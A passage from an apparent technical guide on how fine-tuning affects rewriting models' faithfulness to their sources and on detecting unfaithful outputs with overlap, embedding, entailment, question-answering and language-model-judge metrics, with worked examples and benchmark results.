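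The second stage made the model much better at following instructions, but less faithful to the source. On summaries and full-sentence answers, its faithfulness score fell from 0.82 to 0.55. A model computed this score by checking whether sentences in the source entail those in the output. Overlap with the references fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. The outputs had become longer, which gives a model more chances to add something, but faithfulness also fell clearly among outputs no longer than their references.

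Wu and colleagues instead started with Vicuna-7B, a model already trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning it on the tasks with sources made it more faithful, but its GPT-4 rating for following open-ended instructions fell by 37.9%. The model had learned to give shorter answers, which explains part of the drop. In a separate check, the rating fell by 36.8% overall but by 22.0% among answers that had grown by no more than 10 tokens.

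Mixing the two kinds of data gave a better balance. The researchers then sampled several outputs from the model trained on this mix, rated them for faithfulness, task performance and instruction following, and trained the model on the best. Training on 8,000 such examples improved faithfulness by up to 18.8% over simple mixing, with no loss in instruction following. A smaller set of better examples raised the gain to as much as 31.3%.

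In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on instruction data with or without relevant passages. The models trained with passages were on average 5.5 points more accurate on 11 tests that supplied the necessary information. In one analysis, 60.6% of the tokens they generated attended most to the passage, compared with 23.6% for models trained without passages. But the models trained with passages were worse at answering from memory when there was no passage.

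Llama 3.1 scored about the same on seven tests of general language understanding, 68.4 with passages and 68.2 without. The tests consisted of short tasks with fixed answers, while GPT-4 rated open-ended responses, so this result doesn't contradict the fall in Vicuna's ratings. Lee and colleagues got the best results by keeping two models and choosing between them according to whether the user supplied a passage. For a model that only rewrites text, some loss of recall or open-ended chat skill may be acceptable.

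### What this means for small datasets

None of these experiments measured how much a model uses its source before and after training on a few hundred rewriting pairs. Lee and colleagues compared models trained on 29,000 examples, and the instruction data in *Dancing in Chains* had about 257,000. With a small dataset, the effect could plausibly be weaker or stronger.

Training on a small dataset usually takes fewer steps, which leaves less time to overwrite pretrained skills. It might even end while the model's reliance on context is still rising, since that reliance peaked well before the end of the first pass in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. But after many passes, the model may have memorized many of the references, which it can then predict from their first few words. Further passes would then do little to train it to use the source.

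The type of task probably matters as much as the number of training pairs. A reply such as "um-hum" hardly depends on the preceding conversation, while a rewrite takes nearly every name, number and condition from the source. A fine-tuned model should therefore be more likely to ignore the source in dialogue than in rewriting or translation. The risk should also be greater with repetitive texts, such as notices from clinics that all have the same opening hours.

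A developer can measure how much a reference depends on its source by comparing the loss on the reference with and without the source. If the average loss per token is 0.5 with the source and 3.0 without it, training on the pair strongly encourages the model to use the source. If the loss rises only to 0.6 without the source, the source makes almost no difference. Goyal and colleagues looked only at the loss without the source, which could mislead in a dataset with bad references because invented details also have a high loss. The comparison avoids this problem because the source doesn't make invented details much easier to predict.

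Removing a quarter of the pairs, as they did, would leave only 150 of 200. Writing a few more pairs in which the usual detail is different may be a better use of time. If every clinic in the existing pairs closes at 5 p.m., adding a notice from one that closes at 7 would penalize the model for writing 5 p.m. regardless of the input.

The test with shuffled or missing words would also work on a small dataset. A developer could run it on the same held-out pairs before and after fine-tuning, and a sharp fall in sensitivity would be a warning. Higher sensitivity isn't always better, though, because a model that copies its source word for word would be very sensitive to missing words.

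## Detection by word overlap, embedding similarity and entailment

A developer who trains several versions of a model can't read every output, so some of the checking has to be automatic. Most automatic scores measure how similar two texts are. This works badly when a one-word error changes the text much less than a good rewrite does.

"The clinic kept the £40 deposit" is a faithful paraphrase of the source sentence "The clinic did not refund the 40-pound deposit." The table compares this paraphrase with four outputs that change or lose some of the meaning. Word overlap here is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both sentences. The paraphrase shares four words with the source, so it scores 2 × 4 / (8 + 6) = 0.57.

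| Output | Problem | Word overlap | BLEU against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic kept the £40 deposit. | None | 0.57 | 0 |
| The clinic did refund the 40-pound deposit. | Dropped negation | 0.93 | 52 |
| The clinic did not refund the 50-pound deposit. | Changed number | 0.88 | 71 |
| The clinic did not refund the 40-pound deposit because the patient cancelled late. | Added reason | 0.76 | 56 |
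| The clinic did not refund the deposit. | Missing amount | 0.93 | 73 |

Every error scores higher than the paraphrase on both measures. The errors keep nearly all of the source's wording, while the paraphrase replaces half of it.

For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the comparison text, counting each occurrence there only once. For the output with the changed number, the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. Their product is 0.25, and the score is the fourth root of that, 0.71, or 71 on the usual scale. If the output is shorter than the comparison text, BLEU also multiplies the score by a penalty, which is 0.87 for the output with the dropped negation.

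The paraphrase gets 0 because it has no three-word sequence in common with the source. Researchers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the shares, so one such sentence lowers the overall score but doesn't reduce it to 0.

### Comparing with the source or with a reference

The scores change when outputs are compared with the reference. If the annotator's reference is "The clinic kept the £40 deposit", an output with exactly those words gets 100 and an unchanged copy of the source gets 0.

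When outputs are compared with a reference, the rewording that the task requires therefore raises the score only if the model chooses the annotator's words. The annotator's mistakes also affect the score. If the reference leaves out the amount, an output that also leaves it out will usually score higher than one that keeps it.

Automatic metrics seem to measure content preservation better when they compare a rewrite with its source than with a reference. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, correlated automatic scores with people's ratings of how well rewrites kept the content. For rewrites between formal and informal English, BERTScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.80 when it compared outputs with the source and 0.51 when it compared them with a reference. For rewrites of inappropriate arguments, the correlations were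 0.70 and 0.38.

### How embedding scores work

BERTScore compares token vectors instead of exact words. Each vector has length 1, so the dot product of two of them is their cosine similarity. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

P = (1/|x̂|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · x̂ⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Here xᵢ is a token vector from the comparison text, x̂ⱼ is one from the output, and |x| and |x̂| are the numbers of tokens in the two texts. R falls when the output lacks a counterpart for something in the comparison text, and P falls when the output contains something extra.

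Embedding similarity corrects a weakness of BLEU. *BERTScore* gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". Embedding similarity can match "foreign" with "imported" because their vectors are close.

Vectors for different numbers are also close. Suppose that in the clinic sentence "50-pound" has a similarity of 0.90 to "40-pound", and that each of the seven other words has a similarity of 0.98 to its counterpart. P, R and F are then all (7 × 0.98 + 0.90) / 8 = 0.97. A paraphrase whose words have an average similarity of 0.90 to their counterparts would score lower.

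Even unrelated sentences get fairly high raw scores, so researchers often rescale each raw score F to (F − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.97 becomes 0.85. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their ranking.

Sentence-embedding similarity uses a model to turn each sentence into one vector, then scores the pair by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Because a single vector has to represent everything in the sentence, a detail such as the amount of a deposit may contribute very little to it.

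### Negation, numbers and swapped roles

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested how scores respond to single errors. They made 35 kinds of change to machine translations into English, with about 1,000 examples of most kinds, and scored the original and altered versions against a human reference. BERTScore ranked the original higher 98% of the time, compared with 79% for BLEU.

A developer usually has no undamaged version to compare with, so the size of the drop also matters. Karpinska and colleagues divided the drop for each error by the drop for replacing the whole translation with an empty one (in practice, a full stop). For BERTScore, the ratio was only 0.044 for a wrong number but 0.33 for putting the sentence in lower case. If an undamaged translation scores 0.95 and an empty one 0.45, the wrong number lowers the score to about 0.93 and the lower case to about 0.79.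 Any threshold strict enough to catch the wrong number would also reject harmless differences such as lower case.

BERTScore sometimes rises when the meaning changes. In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" increased it by 0.28%. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations in which a single wrong word reversed the sentiment still had an average BERTScore of 0.85.

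Sentence embeddings also respond weakly to small edits that change the meaning. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) tested a widely used embedding model on the translation errors from *DEMETR*. An unrelated translation lowered its score by 0.98, a negation by 0.14 and a changed number by 0.01.

They then fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, most of them either paraphrases or negations. The drop in score for a negation grew to 0.65, but the drop for a changed number only reached 0.02, and the drop for a replaced name shrank from 0.12 to 0.04. Training on one kind of error evidently doesn't make a score sensitive to the others.

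Negating a long sentence can have almost no effect on its similarity score. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a sentence of about 40 words saying that additional funding may be available for grants to former Fulbright scholars. Changing "may" to "may very well" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two versions raised the similarity to 0.98.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined software that approves a text when its embedding is similar enough to that of another text. People usually keep a statement's wording when they reverse it, so the reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while faithful full rewrites shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, the reversal moved the embedding less than the faithful rewrite did. This does not mean that embeddings carry no information about negation.

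The paper then compared reversals and restatements with similar amounts of word overlap, and the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The embeddings do respond to negation, but more strongly to a change of wording. This limits their use for detecting lost meaning in rewriting tasks, where good outputs are supposed to change the wording.

Swapped roles are hard to detect because every word can stay the same. *BERTScore* tested pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen true paraphrase above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%.

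| | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70.7% | 52.7% |
| BERTScore | 76.1% | 68.5% |
| BERT, trained on ordinary pairs | 96.3% | 35.1% |
| BERT, trained on both kinds | – | 83.1% |

BLEU was hardly better than guessing on the swapped pairs. BERTScore did better but still ranked nearly a third of them wrongly. The classifier trained only on ordinary pairs did worse than chance, presumably because it had learned that shared words indicate a paraphrase. Adding swapped pairs to its training data largely corrected this, so a model can use the information needed to judge these pairs when its training requires it.

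### Why copying scores well

An unchanged copy of the source gets a perfect similarity score, which correctly reflects that no content was lost. But this makes similarity useless for choosing a rewriting model unless a separate score measures whether the model made the required change.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared how well language models rewrite toxic English sentences. BLOOM-7B, given no examples, left most of the sentences toxic, while GPT-3.5, given examples, removed the toxicity from nearly all of them. Yet the embedding similarity between output and source was almost the same, at 76.1 out of 100 for BLOOM-7B and 77.2 for GPT-3.5.

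Averaging the scores can still reward a model for copying its input. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the share of clean outputs, the embedding similarity and BLEU, and GPT-3.5 scored 70.8. A program that copied every toxic sentence unchanged would get about 0, 100 and 100, and its average of 66.7 would beat most of the models they prompted.

Multiplying the scores for each sentence avoids this if a sentence that fails on style gets a style score of 0. The PAN competition's automatic score is calculated this way, but unchanged copies still did fairly well on it, so many of them must have scored well above 0 on its measure of low toxicity.

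### Entailment in both directions

Entailment is closer to what the developer wants to know. An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Swapping the two texts can change the result. A careful reader would give these answers for the clinic sentence.

| Output | Does the source entail the output? | Does the output entail the source? |
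|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes |
| Dropped negation | No | No |
| Changed number | No | No |
| Added reason | No | Yes |
| Missing amount | Yes | No |

Testing whether the source entails the output detects additions and distortions, which the source doesn't support, while testing the reverse detects omissions, because the output no longer supports everything in the source. Only the paraphrase passes both tests, although it had the lowest word overlap.

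Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used entailment to check text generated from data. They used a RoBERTa model already trained to predict entailment and did not train it further. They used simple templates to turn each fact into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."

The entailment method finds omissions by taking the output as the premise and testing whether it entails each fact. To find additions and distortions, it joins all the facts into one premise and tests whether they entail the whole output. In one example, the facts were that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area, and the output was "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave entailment a probability of 0.97 for the riverside fact, 0.04 for the pub fact and 0.11 for the whole output. The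 method therefore reported a hallucination and the omission of the pub fact.

On restaurant descriptions, the method agreed with a purpose-built checking script on whether there was an error in 93.3% of outputs, and on the kind of error in 91.1%. When the method used one generic template for every fact ("The area of Blue Spice is riverside"), agreement on whether there was an error fell to 87.4%. On more varied descriptions of database facts, it agreed with human ratings a little over 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner reread 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged their own method correct in 45 and 42 of them respectively, so its real accuracy is probably higher than these figures.

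Varied wording still caused errors. The method agreed with expert labels on 97.8% of one system's outputs but only 70.0% of descriptions written by people. It rejected "cheap" for a price under £20 and "adult-only" for a restaurant that isn't family friendly. A rewriting model that has learned its annotators' style well may produce many such paraphrases, each of which could cause a false alarm.

### SummaC and AlignScore

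Entailment models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, so they can fail on whole documents. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a model gave a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed its three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence.

Their remedy was to split both texts into sentences and test every pair. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

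| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest number in each column, which is the best support for that summary sentence, and averages them: (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67. A developer who wants to find errors needs to see the 0.04 as well as the average, because in a summary of ten sentences, one unsupported sentence would lower the average by only about a tenth.

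The other version uses every probability in the column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small trained layer turns these counts into a score. The score therefore depends less on a single high value, which could be an error in the entailment model's output.

Laban and colleagues tested the methods on six collections of summaries with human labels. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on consistent summaries and on inconsistent ones, for which guessing gives 50%. The version with the trained layer reached 74.4% overall and the simpler one 72.1%, compared with 61.3% for an entailment model that read the whole document at once. The trained version scored between 62.7% and 89.5% on individual collections, including 66.4% on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had checked.

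These figures depend on a threshold that the researchers set separately for each collection, using hundreds of labelled summaries. Someone with 200 training pairs is unlikely to have that many labelled outputs.

Splitting the texts into sentences can also cause errors when an output sentence combines facts from two source sentences, because neither source sentence entails it alone. Using blocks of two source sentences raised the accuracy of the trained version slightly, to 74.7%. In rewriting, the source is often only one or two sentences long, so the developer can avoid the problem by testing the texts whole.

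*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes AlignScore, a method that Zha and colleagues introduced in 2023. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. A RoBERTa model scores each sentence against every chunk, and the final score is the average of each sentence's best score. The model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection.

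Wang and colleagues compared AlignScore with SummaC, although they left out some of AlignScore's text clean-up, which lowered its results. On five of the six collections that Laban and colleagues used, AlignScore had an AUC of 82.9% and SummaC 80.5%. The gap was much larger on summaries into which GPT-3.5 had inserted errors, where AlignScore had 80.6% and SummaC 59.6%. With a threshold, AlignScore's balanced accuracy was 74.0% on the five collections and 71.9% on the summaries with inserted errors. It had an AUC of 98.3% on pairs with swapped words, but its training data included pairs of that kind.

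AlignScore can still be wrong about small details. In one source, Napoleon married the Archduchess Marie Louise, who was 18. A sentence that called her "Mari Louze" scored 0.97. Another source gave the height of a mountain range as 2,000 feet. The score for a correct sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when Wang and colleagues removed the comma from the number.

They built test sets with altered names and numbers, on which AlignScore's AUC was 64.3% for names and 86.4% for numbers. Their own model, trained on about a tenth as much data plus examples with altered names and numbers, reached 84.8% and 91.8%. The gain on natural errors is probably smaller, because they made the test sets in the same way as the added training examples. Across their four main benchmarks, adding those examples raised the average AUC only from 82.3% to 83.1%.

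A developer can supplement either method with a simple program that checks whether each name and number in the source appears in the output. Both methods check only whether the source supports the output, which is reasonable for summaries. To find omissions in a rewrite, the developer has to swap the texts and run the check again.

### When the task requires a change of meaning

Two-way entailment requires the output to keep everything in the source, which is a problem when the task is to remove something. For example, removing the insult from "The idiots at the clinic did not refund the 40-pound deposit" should give "The clinic did not refund the 40-pound deposit." The source entails this output, but the output doesn't entail the source because it no longer calls anyone an idiot, so a strict check would flag every successful rewrite of this kind as an omission.

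If the task is to turn a negative review positive, the check from source to output fails as well.

Dropping the check from output to source would stop these false alarms, but it would also let through an output that lost the amount. For generators meant to select only some of the facts, Dušek and Kasner suggest the better solution of running the two-way check on the selected facts. For a small rewriting test set, someone could write down what each output has to keep, in this case that the clinic did not refund a deposit of 40 pounds. This takes work, but the list can be reused for every later version of the model.

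Pauli and colleagues propose a score that takes the requested style into account. They give a language model the source and three instructions in turn: rewrite the sentence in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. For each output token, the method takes the highest of the three probabilities, then averages the logarithms:

C = (1/n) Σᵢ log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

Suppose the task is to make the clinic sentence polite. The word "unfortunately" might have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.001, so it contributes log 0.2 = −1.6. The wrong number "50-pound" might have probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.0005, so it contributes log 0.002 = −6.2. A new word lowers the score much less if the requested style makes it likely. An omission lowers the score only if it makes the following words less likely.

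### Agreement with human ratings

Pauli and colleagues tested the scores on existing human ratings and on a set of 500 rewrites they built. For each source, one rewrite changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another stays close to the source's wording but contains an error. For "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the faithful positive rewrite has the presidents strengthening important ties over lunch, while the one with the error has the Chinese president enjoying lunches with the Brazilian first lady.

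The table gives each score's correlation with ratings of content. All the scores compare the output with the source. BLEURT is a BERT model trained to predict human ratings. The last row is the method that takes style into account, which uses a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights.

| | Simplifications by models | Simplifications by people | Detoxification, constructed | All constructed rewrites |
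|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.45 | −0.17 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.78 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Style-aware likelihood | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The similarity scores agreed well with human ratings of simplifications written by models but had almost no relation to the ratings of the constructed rewrites. Pauli and colleagues suspect that successful ordinary outputs happen to be close to the source and failed ones far from it, in which case similarity would predict the ratings without measuring whether the content was preserved.

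The constructed set reverses this pattern by design, so its negative figures exaggerate how misleading the scores would be in normal use. But a fine-tuned model that copies most of its source and changes a number makes the same kind of error as those in the set. The style-aware method did better overall, although its correlation for changes of sentiment was only 0.09, which could be due to chance. A large language model prompted as a judge did best on the constructed set.

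Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, found weaker agreement even on ordinary rewrites by GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and fine-tuned BART models. On English detoxification, the correlation with human ratings of content was 0.14 for BLEU, 0.21 for BERTScore and 0.28 for sentence embeddings. In Hindi, the correlations were 0.45, 0.62 and 0.59.

The English correlations may be low partly because the outputs were good. If raters give nearly every rewrite full marks for content, the correlation depends on a few failures. For example, the distance between the grammatical structures of the two sentences had a correlation of 0.48 with the English ratings, but only 0.21 when calculated from ranks, which limits the effect of extreme cases.

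Masking the style words before comparing the texts mostly made the scores worse in the paper's own figures, although the paper describes the masked scores as slightly better than the ordinary ones. For English changes of sentiment, masking lowered the correlation of sentence embeddings from 0.54 to 0.36, and for English detoxification from 0.28 to 0.23.

Before relying on a score, a developer can test it on examples built like those in the constructed set. The references in the labelled pairs, where they are good, serve as the faithful rewrites. The developer can make the unfaithful ones by copying some of the sources and changing a number, a name or a "not" in each. If the altered copies score higher than the references, the score will also rank a model that makes such mistakes above one that rewrites faithfully.

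## Detection by question answering, language-model judges and human raters

A similarity or entailment score for a whole text doesn't show which detail is wrong. Developers need to know this to correct the training pairs, so researchers have tried checking a text one question or claim at a time. A prompted large language model or a human reader can also compare the two texts.

### Asking both texts the same question

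If an output is consistent with its source, a question should get much the same answer from either text. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built an early check on this idea. Later versions usually work like this:

1. Software picks out phrases in the output, such as names and other noun phrases, as the expected answers.
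2. A model writes a question for each phrase, using the output as context.
3. A question-answering model tries each question on the output itself, and the software discards any that it can't answer.
4. The same model answers the remaining questions from the source.
5. The software compares these answers with the expected ones and averages the results.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the source is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The question for the phrase "the Bucks" is "Who did the Knicks beat?" The answer from the source is "the Rockets", which scores only 0.20 out of 1 for similarity to the expected answer.

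The summary also leaves out the excited fans, but this check can't detect that because every question comes from the summary. Finding omissions requires questions from the source, such as "Who was excited?", which can't be answered from the summary. The choice of which text to take questions from therefore matters in the same way as the direction of an entailment test.

*QuestEval* (2021) generates questions from both the source and the summary. Fabbri and colleagues object that using questions from the source may conflate accuracy with relevance, since a good summary might leave out some of the source's details. The objection is weaker for a rewrite that is supposed to keep everything.

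Fabbri and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter. With the best version of every part, balanced accuracy was 77.5% on summaries set aside for tuning. Each row of the table replaces only one part.

| Part | Best version | Replacement | Accuracy with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | All noun phrases | Named entities only | 66.4% |
| Question writer | BART-large | T5-base | 67.0% |
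| Question answerer | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7% |
| Comparison of answers | Trained similarity model | Exact match | 68.4% |
| Unanswerable questions | Discard if the summary can't answer; score 0 if the source can't | Neither rule | 67.4% |

Results depended heavily on the choice and wording of the questions and little on the question-answering model. Named entities yielded only about three questions per summary, compared with more than ten for noun phrases. The best question-generation model produced the longest questions, averaging about 17 tokens, and mostly reused the summary's words.

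On the test summaries, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, the best entailment method 75.7% and QuestEval 68.2%. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC, fitted to labelled summaries, scored 79.5%, so the two kinds of check seem to catch partly different errors. QAFactEval did much worse on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, scoring 63.1%.

In one failure, a correct summary about the rock group Twisted Sister read "The band will perform two shows", and the question was "Who will perform two shows?" The article contained the answer, but the question-answering model classified the question as unanswerable, so the summary scored 0. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it gave "Twisted Sister", which scored 0.80.

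### Why the questions don't locate the errors

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) reports that a trivial program located errors in summaries better than two question-answering metrics, QAFactEval and QuestEval, on all three test sets. Question answering seems well suited to this task because each question concerns one phrase. The program simply marked any noun, number, adjective or pronoun that wasn't in the source as an error. The results were scored against summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong.

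The main cause is that questions repeat errors in the output. In the basketball example, the other phrase, "the Knicks", would give the question "Who beat the Bucks?" Nobody in the source beat the Bucks, so a good question-answering model should find no answer. The correct phrase would then look even worse than the wrong one. For one set of inaccurate BBC summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained a detail that the article didn't support.

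Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths, but the questions located errors no better than automatic ones did, whatever their length. Long questions repeated more of the summary's errors, and short ones were ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" had one answer in a summary that mentioned only Cambridgeshire, but several in the article, which also reported heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire.

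Some errors never lead to a question, since about 26% of the wrong tokens were outside names and noun phrases. For example, changing "can" to "has to" in the clinic notice leaves every noun phrase the same. The question "Who does the clinic have to turn away?" would probably still get the expected answer from the source, even though the notice only allows the clinic to turn people away.

Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment instead. They point out that asking a question that contains nearly the whole sentence is already a weak form of entailment test, with an extra step that can go wrong.

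### Splitting a text into claims

A checker can work without questions by splitting the output into short claims and testing whether the source supports each one. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary saying that some airlines regard weather and labor problems as beyond their control, but experts disagree. This sentence makes four claims, since it gives the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement on both weather and labor. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labor, so only the claim that experts disagree about weather is unsupported.

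A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 claims, so testing each against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. MiniCheck therefore trained small models to do these checks in place of a large one. Few real errors are labelled, so it used GPT-4 to make training examples in two ways.

One method starts from a claim, such as "Anna moved to Paris before her brother did." GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the claim only in combination, such as "Anna moved to Paris in 2010" and "Her brother followed in 2014." It then writes one document that includes both facts and another that leaves one out. Only the first document supports the claim. Because the claim is the same in both cases, a model can't use it alone to tell which document supports it, so the model has to learn to combine facts from the document.

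The other method starts from a real document, which the software divides into three parts. GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. The software then deletes that part's sentences one at a time, and an entailment check tests which claims in the summary still have support. These examples are closer to the documents that the model will be used on.

The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset and fine-tuned a Flan-T5 model with 770 million weights on the combined set. They tested it on a new benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets in which people had judged whether documents support statements. Language models wrote most of the statements, and no errors were deliberately inserted.

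| | Balanced accuracy | Cost of checking 13,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | $1.87 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |

The comparison used the same threshold for every dataset, so a developer without labelled outputs could expect results closer to these figures than to the earlier ones for QAFactEval. MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 and cost less than 1/400 as much. But 75% is not very high when guessing gives 50%.

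In these tests, MiniCheck checked whole sentences. Splitting the sentences into claims first raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, and required two to four times as many checks. Splitting doesn't reliably make the verdict more accurate, but it is still useful for showing a developer which part of a sentence has no support.

### Language-model judges on hard cases

A language-model judge is a large model prompted to compare an output with its source and report errors. Judges need no training data and can generate explanations for their verdicts, but it is hard to know how far to trust them.

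Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, tested judges and trained detectors on summaries that were hard to classify. They looked for passages where five automatic detectors often disagreed about summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People then annotated 660 summaries of 66 passages. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-3.5 got 44.9%, which is worse than guessing.

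These scores make the detectors look worse than they are in normal use. If two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, so choosing such cases guarantees low scores for the detectors involved. The benchmark shows that the remaining errors are hard to detect, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested newer judges on the same summaries, except those with borderline labels. They compared three prompts, instructing the judge either to verify a list of claims, to give a verdict on the whole summary in a fixed format, or to reason step by step before giving its verdict.

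| Balanced accuracy on FaithBench | List of claims | Whole summary | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 66.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 65.9% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini | 67.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% |

The choice of prompt changed Llama's result by almost 8 points, more than the gap between the best results of Llama and o3-mini. The ranking of the prompts isn't stable. Averaged over FaithBench and three other datasets, GPT-4o did best with the step-by-step prompt, at 77.4%. GPT-4o with this prompt had helped to select the FaithBench passages, which lowers its score there. A developer can't assume that a prompt that worked in one study will suit another task.

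Examples helped much more than rewording. Tamber and colleagues gave the judge the other nine summaries of the same passage, with the errors people had marked in them. This method, which they call FaithJudge, raised o3-mini's accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0%. The model caught 322 of the 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones.

FaithJudge works only for sources that already have annotated outputs. It suits a developer who tests every version of a rewriting model on the same 100 sources, because annotated outputs from earlier versions can guide the judge when it checks the next one. The judge may still miss a kind of error that no earlier version made.

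Reasoning models have raised the scores on less extreme cases. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on an extended LLM-AggreFact and a further dataset. It reports F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over the supported and unsupported statements. GPT-4o scored 76.1, o3 82.1 and GPT-4.1 83.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 when it answered immediately and 84.4 when it reasoned first, a gain of 7.6 points, which is larger than most of the differences between models.

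FaithLens has only 8 billion weights but did better than GPT-5.2 and o3. It was trained to explain each verdict and rewarded when the explanation enabled a weaker model to reach the correct answer. An explanation can be useful to another model without describing how FaithLens reached its verdict.

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to meaning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research on how they react to the order of the texts, expressions of uncertainty and phrases inserted to raise the score. When a judge compares two outputs, a developer can present them in both orders and count a preference only if the two verdicts agree.

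Expressions of uncertainty are harder to rewrite, because the difference between "may" and "must" can be what the judge should detect. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) cites work on "preference leakage", where a judge favours a model trained on text generated by the judge itself or a related model. Someone who used a language model to write extra training pairs should therefore choose an unrelated model as the judge.

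### Why judges miss omissions

Judges are much worse at finding omissions than unsupported statements, because an omission leaves nothing in the output for them to examine.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can identify missing text. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of changes to computer code. They then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked for the missing lines, which a short program could find perfectly.

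The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning had 69.6 and GPT-4.1 had 49.3. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single lost condition would be especially hard to detect.

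Placing the instructions after the two versions instead of before them also lowered Claude's score on poems with varying numbers of missing lines from 78.8 to 66.1.

Fu and colleagues suggest that models overlook missing lines because the attention mechanism can attend to words but not to a gap. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a model can also use the markers to locate and count the missing lines.

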